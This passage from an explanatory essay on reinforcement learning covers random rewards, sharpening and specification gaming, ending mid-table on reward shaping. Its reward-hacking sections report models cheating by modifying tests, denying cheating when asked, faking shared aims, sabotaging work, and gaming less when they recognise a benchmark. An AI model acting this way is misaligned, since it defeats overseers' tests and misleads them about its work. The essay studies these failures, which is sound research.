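In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. With a 20% limit, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping applies, while one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that this favours what the model already does often. In their runs without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance.

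Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They trained the same model with random rewards, and clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is less convincing than the runs, because the unclipped part should roughly average out under random rewards, while even a small correction can add up if it keeps the same direction.

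Chen and colleagues suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to strong models. For $n$ correct answers out of 16, they calculate the expected damage as $n(16-n)/16$, which is 4 when half the answers are correct and about 0.9 when 15 are. This helps explain why strong models train more smoothly. But the total signal from correct rewards is given by the same formula, so random rewards remove all of it on average, and the formula doesn't explain where an improvement comes from.

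A simpler explanation is that the model's training data included the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. On a benchmark released after the model, it completed none of the problems exactly.

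Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have leaked. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026) concludes that the paradox arises because spurious rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve stored answers.

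But leaked questions can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems too. The study used versions of an OLMo model saved at different points in its original training. Early versions hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. With versions saved after training had moved to more selective, task-focused text, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

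In the most informative experiment, two neighbouring versions of a language model learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. The earlier version started at 2.5% accuracy and the later one at 13.5%.

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Mean gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 4.5 | 80.0% |
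| Later version | Earlier version | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The quality of the answers can't explain why the later version gained more from the same set. However, the best results are easy to overinterpret. Each row covers 16 runs, and in the second row the run that reached 80% accounts for over 90% of the total gain. The other 15 gained less than half a point on average. That looks like drift from a starting point where a chance change can have a large effect. The last row is better evidence of a general tendency, because its average gain is still nearly 12 points without the best run.

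*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, considers the cause unresolved because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The leak makes MATH-500 a poor test for Qwen, but the experiments also consistently show that the starting model matters a great deal. A rise in test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

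### Solutions close to the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a more general account of this influence. They argue that when many policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those close to the starting policy. This is the "small change" sense of simplicity. They measure distance by the *KL divergence*

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

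averaged over questions $x$ from the new task. Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one and $y$ is an answer. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. It becomes large if training makes the starting model's usual answers rare.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. Some runs used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Others used *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to copy answers it is given. When both methods reached similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their performance on unrelated tests, while the fine-tuned models lost much more.

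In a smaller experiment, a network had to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. Calling an 8 a 2 counted as correct, and the task didn't specify which even digit to choose. The KL divergence on this task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about an older task, compared with 71% for language models. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in the digit experiment.

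Fine-tuning on the perfectly accurate labelling that was closest to the starting network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so closeness to the starting network seems to protect old abilities, however training achieves it. Reinforcement learning stays close because it is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written. Methods that used the model's own answers stayed closer than methods that used other answers, whether or not they penalised wrong ones.

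Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient converges to the successful policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the same measure with the two models swapped. The three-action example shows that this doesn't hold for every policy-gradient learner. The closest successful policy keeps the original 3-to-2 ratio between the two good actions, as replicator dynamics do. When failures are down to 1%, its divergence from the starting policy is about 0.64. The flat softmax policy is fairly close, at about 0.76, but it exaggerates the starting preference for A over B and by then strongly favours A. A policy that always chose B would be at 1.61.

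A similar pattern may hold when the reward comes from people's preferences. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how models balance being informative with being kind. The choice of base model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training algorithm.

### A simple change to the weights

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examines models' weights. Most of a model's weights are in large tables called matrices. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but a *rank-1* change to it can be described by just two lists of 4,000 numbers, because each entry changes by the product of one number from each list.

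The researchers split the change that full reinforcement learning made to each of a model's matrices into rank-1 parts. They kept only the largest part, rescaled it and added it to the starting model. On average, the result had 99.17% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. The largest part also grew along a nearly straight path, so they could estimate its final value from early in training. That made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the performance. Models trained by fine-tuning or by copying another model showed neither pattern.

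The paper describes this as recovering over 99% of the gain, but its measure is a ratio of final accuracies. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a model with 99% of the final accuracy would score 79.2% and recover 96% of the gain. The result is still striking. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their weight changes had full rank, but one part of a full-rank change could still produce most of the effect.

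A simple change to the weights fits the idea that training strengthens something the model could already do, but it is far from proof. A small change in the right place could also connect old abilities in a new way.

### Whether training adds abilities

Yue and colleagues studied this question using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the chance to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

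Yue and colleagues found this reversal in mathematics, coding and problems with images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that such training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Learning from a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

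Wu and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. On their leak-free arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards took the model beyond what it could originally solve in 16 attempts. This is a fairly weak test, because Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning capacity when training follows a curriculum, which usually means progressing from easier to harder problems.

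A curriculum could help by making correct solutions common enough to reward. If a solution needs five steps and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time, the whole solution has a probability of one in 10 billion, so training would almost never produce one to reward. If training on easier problems first raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 59% of the time. The base model could already produce each step, but in practice the ability to solve the whole problem is new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random typing would produce a correct solution, so whether an ability is "already present" depends on how many attempts one counts.

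A model's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how much ability training can bring out. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo versions that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After training with the same correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

"Sharpening" describes many of the 2025 experiments well, but it doesn't necessarily apply to all reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would let a model outperform its base model when both get many attempts at each problem.

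### Losing other correct methods

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a model can lose variety in its answers as its accuracy improves. Planning is represented as finding a route through a network of 100 points joined by one-way links. The model writes out a route one point at a time and earns a reward of 1 if the whole route is valid. Many different routes can be valid.

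They prove that, with this reward, policy gradient has the same loss function as supervised fine-tuning on the correct routes the model has just produced. Policy gradient's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning comes from exploration, because the model can find valid routes missing from its original examples and learn from them. This is another reason to doubt that training can only make a model repeat what it was taught.

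But variety keeps falling even after every training answer is correct. This version of policy gradient doesn't subtract the group's average reward, so each correct route becomes more likely whenever the model samples it, and random drift can eventually leave only one. GRPO does subtract the average, so it should lose variety only while some answers are still wrong.

In Wang and colleagues' analysis, a penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves variety but lowers accuracy somewhat. However, when Yue and colleagues added a small penalty of this kind to larger models, accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same, but success within 128 attempts was much lower. Making the trained model's answers more random didn't close the gap with the base model either.

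Wang and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which trains a model to estimate the future reward of each possible step. Two equally good steps can then keep equal estimates, so training does not favour one over the other. When they rewarded only the finished route, the estimates became biased. The model preserved several correct routes once they added rewards for individual steps.

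## Specification gaming: when the easiest high score is not the intended one

*Specification gaming* is behaviour that scores well on the literal measure without doing what its designer intended. People who train language models usually call it *reward hacking*. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of a robot arm that had to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. Picking up a brick and placing it is fairly hard, so the agent flipped the red one over instead, which put its bottom face on top.

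Someone who only wanted to compare learning algorithms might be pleased with this result, since the agent found a way to score. Krakovna and colleagues put it on the same spectrum as Move 37, the AlphaGo move that surprised human experts and helped the program beat Lee Sedol at Go. They concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The difference depends on what the designer wanted, which the score does not record.

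An early case was the evolved circuits that amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of oscillating. A more famous one comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game CoastRunners, players race boats but earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed points would reflect progress in the race. Its agent found a lagoon where it could drive in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average scored 20% more than human players.

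*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 that researchers sent in. One of its four categories is misspecified fitness functions. In one case, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on how fast they moved over the ground, and some evolved to be tall and rigid and got their speed by falling over. Lehman and colleagues call the collection a "greatest hits", so it can't show how often such cases occur.

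### When a shortcut spreads

Under policy gradient, the preference for each solution changes by $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$, its probability times its advantage. An unintended solution therefore spreads if the model produces it often enough and it scores above average. If it scores exactly as well as the intended solution, which one the model learns depends on the starting probabilities and chance, as in the earlier example with two equally good actions. But shortcuts often score better, because they also work on tasks the model can't otherwise do.

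Geodesic models this case with an honest method that succeeds 80% of the time and a shortcut that always succeeds, so their average rewards are 0.8 and 1. An outright failure earns 0. The table shows one training step of size 1, starting from a model that fails outright 60% of the time and has an average reward of 0.34.

| | Honest method | Shortcut | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
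| Starting probability | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Advantage | +0.46 | +0.66 | −0.34 |
| Change in preference | +0.138 | +0.066 | −0.204 |

The shortcut has the larger advantage, but the model uses the honest method three times as often, so its preference for the honest method rises about twice as much as its preference for the shortcut. The gap between the two therefore widens at first, and an observer would see a model learning to do the task properly.

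The lead doesn't last, because the average reward rises as failures become rare. It passes 0.8 once failures are less than a quarter as common as the shortcut. From then on, the honest method has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely.

One can calculate how long the change takes once failures have gone. Let $h$ be the shortcut's probability, so the honest method has probability $1-h$. The gap between their preferences then grows at a rate of $0.4\,h(1-h)$, which means that

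$$\frac{dh}{dt} = 0.4\,h^2(1-h)^2$$

Integrating this from a starting value $h_0$ gives the number of steps until the model uses the shortcut half the time:

$$T = 2.5\left[\frac{1}{h_0}-\frac{1}{1-h_0}+2\ln\frac{1-h_0}{h_0}\right]$$

For small $h_0$, the first term is by far the largest, so a shortcut that is ten times rarer takes nearly ten times as long. Replicator dynamics, which roughly describe an evolving population, lack the extra factor of probability, so under them the same change adds only about 12 steps.

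| Shortcut's probability when failures have gone | Steps to 50%, policy gradient | Steps to 50%, replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 | 11 |
| 1% | 270 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 2,532 | 35 |

In this model, a low starting probability only delays the shortcut. But real training runs end, so a long enough delay may be all a developer needs. Making the AI better at the task also lengthens the delay. If honest attempts succeeded 99% of the time instead of 80%, the shortcut's lead in reward would be a twentieth as large and the delay 20 times as long.

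Sampling makes the delay less reliable. Suppose the model initially uses the shortcut in 2% of its answers and the honest method in 30%, and it samples four answers at a time. The exact gradient would raise the preference for the shortcut by about 0.015. A group with one shortcut and three failures raises it by about 0.19, nearly 13 times as much, which makes another shortcut more likely in the next group. In Geodesic's simulations, some starting points that led to the honest method under the exact gradient sometimes led to the shortcut with sampling.

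This calculation treats 80% as the success rate on a single task, but a model might instead solve four fifths of its tasks reliably and the rest hardly ever. The shortcut then earns nothing extra on the tasks the model can already do. On the others, it may be the only answer in its group that earns a reward, and GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out this effect on difficult tasks. The effect suggests that gaming would often start on tasks that are too hard for the model, though shared weights could carry the habit over to easier ones.

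*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a real training set-up with a similar structure. A model earns a reward for declaring that a statement is derivable, or that a program is correct, whether or not this is true. The researchers measured how often the honest alternative succeeds. Honesty may start at a disadvantage if it requires finding a counterexample, because that can be harder for models than solving the original problem.

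### Scores that nobody can game

A designer might hope to avoid all this by choosing a score that never rises when the results get worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a score exists. They compare the *proxy* reward used in training with the *true* reward, which measures what the designer wants. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

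$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the score but makes the results worse. If no two policies fit this description, the pair is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always either cleans a room or leaves it. A higher score then means at least one more clean room among the attic and bedroom, and leaving the kitchen dirty can at most cancel that gain. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 while cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more, scores 0.

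Even the first proxy fails when robots can behave randomly. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and never does anything else averages 0.5 by either measure. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 by the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the worse robot gets the higher proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable in only two cases. Either the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is useless because it gives every policy the same value.

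The proof relies on the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ counts how often the policy does so, usually with later visits counting for less. If two such sums rank policies differently, they increase in different directions. When a policy can change slightly in every direction, some change must raise one sum and lower the other. This remains true if one considers only policies that score close to the best possible, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. With a finite list of policies there are gaps between them, and Skalse and colleagues show that some useful unhackable proxy then always exists, as long as the policies don't all behave identically.

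The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a reward that doesn't depend on earlier history, and a set of policies in which every choice can vary independently. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so its choices can't all vary independently, and the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. Skalse and colleagues leave the question open for most infinite sets of policies restricted in this way. Still, the restriction probably doesn't rule out every harmful pair of policies.

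This result is a particular problem for implicit performance measures, because a score for one outcome leaves out other things people care about, such as damage done along the way. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will invariably be hackable when it is treated as a proxy for people's broader values.

But a hackable reward doesn't have to lead to gaming. The theorem shows only that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and training may never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues mention an experiment in which optimising flawed proxies led to gaming in five of nine settings. Their definition also includes harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty would have a low score and a high true value, but there is no need to worry that training will miss this policy.

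*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a definition of reward hacking should apply only to reasonable proxies and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theory to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. With a large set of policies, some exploitation of the model's errors is essentially unavoidable. The conditions that rule out reward hacking in finite sets of policies don't rule out this exploitation.

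### Measured rates in language models

Gaming is hard to measure when it passes the same tests as honest success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. It changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In the one-off version, a single test expected a wrong answer. In the conflicting version, two tests required different results from the same input. The prompts told models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so any model that passed must have cheated.

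The tasks were short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to large software projects from SWE-bench. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the strongest models at the time, varied widely with the set-up.

| Tasks | Changed tests | Conditions | GPT-5 cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large projects | One-off | Strict prompt | 76% |
| Large projects | Conflicting | Strict prompt | 54% |
| Large projects | Conflicting | Looser prompt | 66% |
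| Large projects | Conflicting | Strict prompt, option to stop and alert a person | 9% |
| Short problems | One-off | Strict prompt | 2.9% |
| Short problems | Conflicting | Loosest prompts | Up to 92% |
| Short problems | Conflicting | Strict prompt | 1% |

The strict prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Since the same model could cheat on 1% or 92% of the same problems, a single gaming rate means little without a description of the test.

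Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Giving models several attempts with feedback raised their average success on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%. More capable models generally cheated more on the large projects, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

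*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of these tests, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

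Such a wide gap suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce gaming, but a low rate could also mean that a model recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a test prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a benchmark task that nobody had designed as a trap, so its low rates in obvious tests probably make it look more honest than it is.

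### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to game coding tests can also start to behave badly elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a pretrained model extra documents about reward hacking, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its production models. The model learned to game the environments, and it also behaved worse on all of the researchers' tests of misalignment. It pretended to share its trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work.

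Three remedies worked: preventing the gaming, giving the model more varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that gaming is acceptable there. Inoculation prompting worked even though the model can still learn to game the tests. If the prompt permits the shortcut, taking it no longer requires a willingness to break rules, so training is less likely to strengthen that willingness along with the shortcut. Strengthening the two together would be another case of hitchhiking through shared weights.

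The extra documents make the result harder to apply to ordinary training. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in preliminary work (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*) that documents that discuss gaming without showing how to do it can increase or decrease how much a model games. The documents in the 2025 experiment may therefore have made the model more likely to take the shortcut at the start, and may also have affected what it associated with gaming. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own version of the experiment and released the code and some of the trained models, so other researchers can test how much the set-up matters.

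Training may also teach a model a general tendency to do what its grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more. A model with this tendency could exploit a loophole in a new test without having seen a similar one.

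There is also some evidence from outside training. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models, which had been told they were in a simulation, discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. One might expect this behaviour if training had rewarded results at any cost, but the incidents alone can't show that gaming in training caused it. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it is fixing or removing environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

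### Whether the shortcut is the simpler solution

Specification gaming can look like simplicity bias with an unwelcome result, since flipping a brick is easier than stacking it and falling over is easier than walking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a small Qwen language model that was trained on mathematics problems with a hint in the prompt. The model learned to copy the hint and failed when the researchers removed or replaced it. Copying takes much less computation than solving the problem, so the paper uses low reasoning effort as a sign of gaming.

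This sign would fail for a shortcut that takes more effort than the task. Some of the cheating that Zhong and colleagues observed was crude, but some involved fairly elaborate code. Krakovna and colleagues likewise expect a very good learning algorithm to find intricate loopholes that a weaker one would miss. The boat's circuit of the lagoon was short, but the boat had to hit each target just as it reappeared.

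Even a simple shortcut can be one the model almost never tries. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* looked for 14 families of gaming in 174,760 answers a model gave before training and found 19 cases, or about one in 9,200. The researchers then trained the model with a flawed AI judge as its only source of reward, so training could strengthen a loophole only if the model tried it and the judge accepted it. To predict which loophole the model would exploit first, they used *exposure*, which combines how often the model tries a loophole with how often the judge rewards it. In one set of 12 runs, the first loophole exploited had the highest exposure every time, but it was the one the judge accepted most readily in only six.

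Exposure also helps explain why gaming sometimes hardly appears. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models against a checker with a known weakness and compared its scores with those of a secure checker. The gap between the scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and no run within the researchers' resources produced a high rate of gaming. Even part of that small gap came from genuine but faulty attempts that the weak checker failed to catch. *SimHack* (2026) suggests that the training recipe can delay widespread gaming while the model still learns the task.

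A model doesn't need to find a rare flaw to exploit a judge that makes frequent mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two AI judges that checked answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria. The weaker judge agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time and the stronger one 92%. Training with the weaker judge sharply raised the scores that judge gave, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. The stronger judge reduced the problem, but throughout training the model continued to gain credit that the panel would not have given.

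The order in which a model finds solutions can also mislead its designer. Skalse and colleagues worry that a model may first learn simple behaviours that do what the designer wants but score below the maximum. The score and the real results then improve together, and the designer comes to trust the score. In Geodesic's model, the honest method is one such behaviour. If a shortcut started at 0.1%, the good results would continue for more than 2,000 steps before the shortcut became as common as honest work.

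## Adding rewards for behaviour: what it fixes and what it costs

Gaming is one reason to score behaviour as well as results, but researchers who evolved robots usually had a more basic one. When a task is hard, every early candidate may fail, and an outcome score then gives selection no basis for choosing between them. This is the *bootstrap problem*. Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen, in *Structured Composition of Evolved Robotic Controllers*, consider it one of the main reasons nobody had reported evolving controllers for complex tasks.

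Suppose one random controller in 10,000 can complete a task. A first generation of 100 then has about a 1% chance of containing a success. Otherwise every controller scores 0, the algorithm in effect picks parents at random, and the population drifts. The same difficulty arises when training a language model on a problem it can't yet solve. If it generates 16 answers and all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change.

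The light-switching task could have failed in this way, since a robot earned nothing until it had visited the switch and then the lamp. It probably avoided this because a robot that wanders a small arena for 50 seconds sometimes crosses both patches by accident. Floreano and Urzelai's adaptive controllers were especially likely to wander because their random starting connections made every run begin with random movements.

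### Easier stages and partial credit

One remedy is to start with an easier task. Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen evolved controllers to catch prey that at first stood still, then moved faster and faster. According to Duarte and colleagues, the staged training got evolution started and produced more efficient and more general controllers than evolving on the full task from the beginning.

Training in stages doesn't always help. Anders Christensen and Marco Dorigo evolved a group of connected robots to approach a light while avoiding holes. They tried teaching the parts of the task one after another and making the surroundings gradually harder, but neither worked better than evolving the whole task at once. The two parts were closely linked, so a way of driving that works when there is only a light may be a bad starting point for learning to avoid holes as well.

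Another option is to evolve separate controllers and combine them. Duarte and colleagues gave a small robot the task of leaving a room, finding a teammate in a maze and leading it back. They split the task into parts, evolved networks for the parts, and then evolved further networks, called arbitrators, to choose which network should control the robot. Where the full task was too hard to score usefully, they could score an arbitrator on whether it activated a suitable network rather than on whether it completed the rescue. The combined controller succeeded in over 90% of attempts, both in simulation and on real robots.

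A *tailored* measure, which mixes outcome terms with behaviour terms or partial credit, can help without any stages. For the first part of the rescue, Duarte and colleagues used one formula for robots that got out of the room and another for those that didn't:

$$F_{\text{out}} = 5 + \frac{1000-t}{1000} \qquad\qquad F_{\text{in}} = \frac{D-d}{D}$$

Here $t$ is the number of control cycles the robot took to leave, out of 1,000. $D$ is the distance from the centre of the room to the exit, and $d$ is the closest the robot came to the exit. A robot that gets halfway to the exit scores 0.5, while one that leaves after 400 cycles scores 5.6. Because of the 5, any robot that gets out scores higher than any robot that doesn't.

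Partial credit made a start possible, but even with this careful design, only three of ten evolutionary runs produced controllers that left the room more than 90% of the time. The other runs got stuck with robots that spun or drove in circles, often crashed, and sometimes found the exit by chance.

### Competition

Competition can produce differences in score without reward terms for specific behaviours. If predators are scored by how quickly they touch their prey, some will do better than others even when all of them are clumsy. As the prey improve, the predators' task gets harder, so nobody has to design a series of harder tasks. Similarly, a chess program that plays against itself wins as often as it loses, however badly it plays at first.

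A competitive score measures only relative skill. In a contest between predators and prey, the predators' average score can stay the same while both sides improve or cycle through strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors. Competition also doesn't solve every bootstrap problem. Two robots could compete to deliver more objects to a nest, but if neither can deliver any, every contest is a draw.

### Weights, local optima and foresight

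When a score has several terms, someone has to decide how much each one counts. In an invented example, a robot earns 1 point for each object it delivers to its nest, plus a bonus each time it grips an object. The bonus is meant to help evolution get started. A delivery takes 12 seconds, while gripping an object and dropping it on the spot takes 2. The table shows the scores for one minute.

| Habit | Grips | Deliveries | Score with a bonus of 0.1 | Score with a bonus of 0.3 |
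|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grips and drops on the spot | 30 | 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Carries objects off but loses them | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Delivers objects | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

With a bonus of 0.3, gripping and dropping is the best strategy. The bonus stops being safe at 0.2, a limit that depends on how fast the robot can perform each action. A designer would seldom know this limit before training, so choosing the weights usually takes trial and error.

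A bonus of 0.1 puts the strategies in the right order but creates a *local optimum*, a solution that scores higher than every small variation on it. A robot that grips and drops objects scores 3. If a mutation makes it carry them away without reaching the nest, its score falls to 0.5, so selection removes the mutation even though it is a step towards delivering objects.

The bonus also limits the solutions to those the designer had in mind. A robot that pushed five objects to the nest without gripping them would score 5 and lose to the gripping robot, although the result is the same. Nelson and colleagues observe that many experiments on simple behaviours, such as approaching a light or avoiding obstacles, used complex scores that strongly favoured a solution the researchers already knew. By contrast, of the four studies they cite for the most complex evolved behaviours, three used scores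 with relatively little prior knowledge. This is encouraging for simple outcome scores, but they also note that researchers probably don't publish most of their failures, so many simple scores could have failed without being reported.

### A bicycle that went in circles

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm published a well-known example of a bonus that led to unwanted behaviour in 1998. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal, but at first they didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

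An agent rewarded for progress can earn more by circling than by reaching its goal. Suppose it earns one point for each metre it moves towards a goal 1 km away and loses none for moving away. If it rides straight there, it earns 1,000 points. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 m, it gets 60 m closer during half of each lap and 60 m further away during the other half, so each lap earns 60 points. After 17 laps, it has 1,020 points. If it lost a point for every metre it moved away, each lap would earn nothing.

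### Bonuses that leave the best policies unchanged

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the remedy for circling into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is typically higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the bonus

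$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

in addition to its normal reward. Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward $t$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. The theorem states that these bonuses never change which policies are optimal.

The proof adds up the discounted bonuses over a run of $T$ steps:

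$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, and the first term on the right disappears. If the task goes on forever, that term shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. This sum is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change their ranking.

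For example, suppose a task has three states in a row, A, B and G. The agent starts at A and can move to B. From B it can go back to A or on to G, where it receives a reward of 1 and the task ends. The discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. A designer might give a simple bonus of 0.5 for each move from A to B, or use a potential-based bonus with $\Phi(B)=0.5$ and $\Phi(A)=\Phi(G)=0$.

| | Task reward only | With simple bonus | With potential-based bonus |
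|---|---|---|---|
| Move from A to B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
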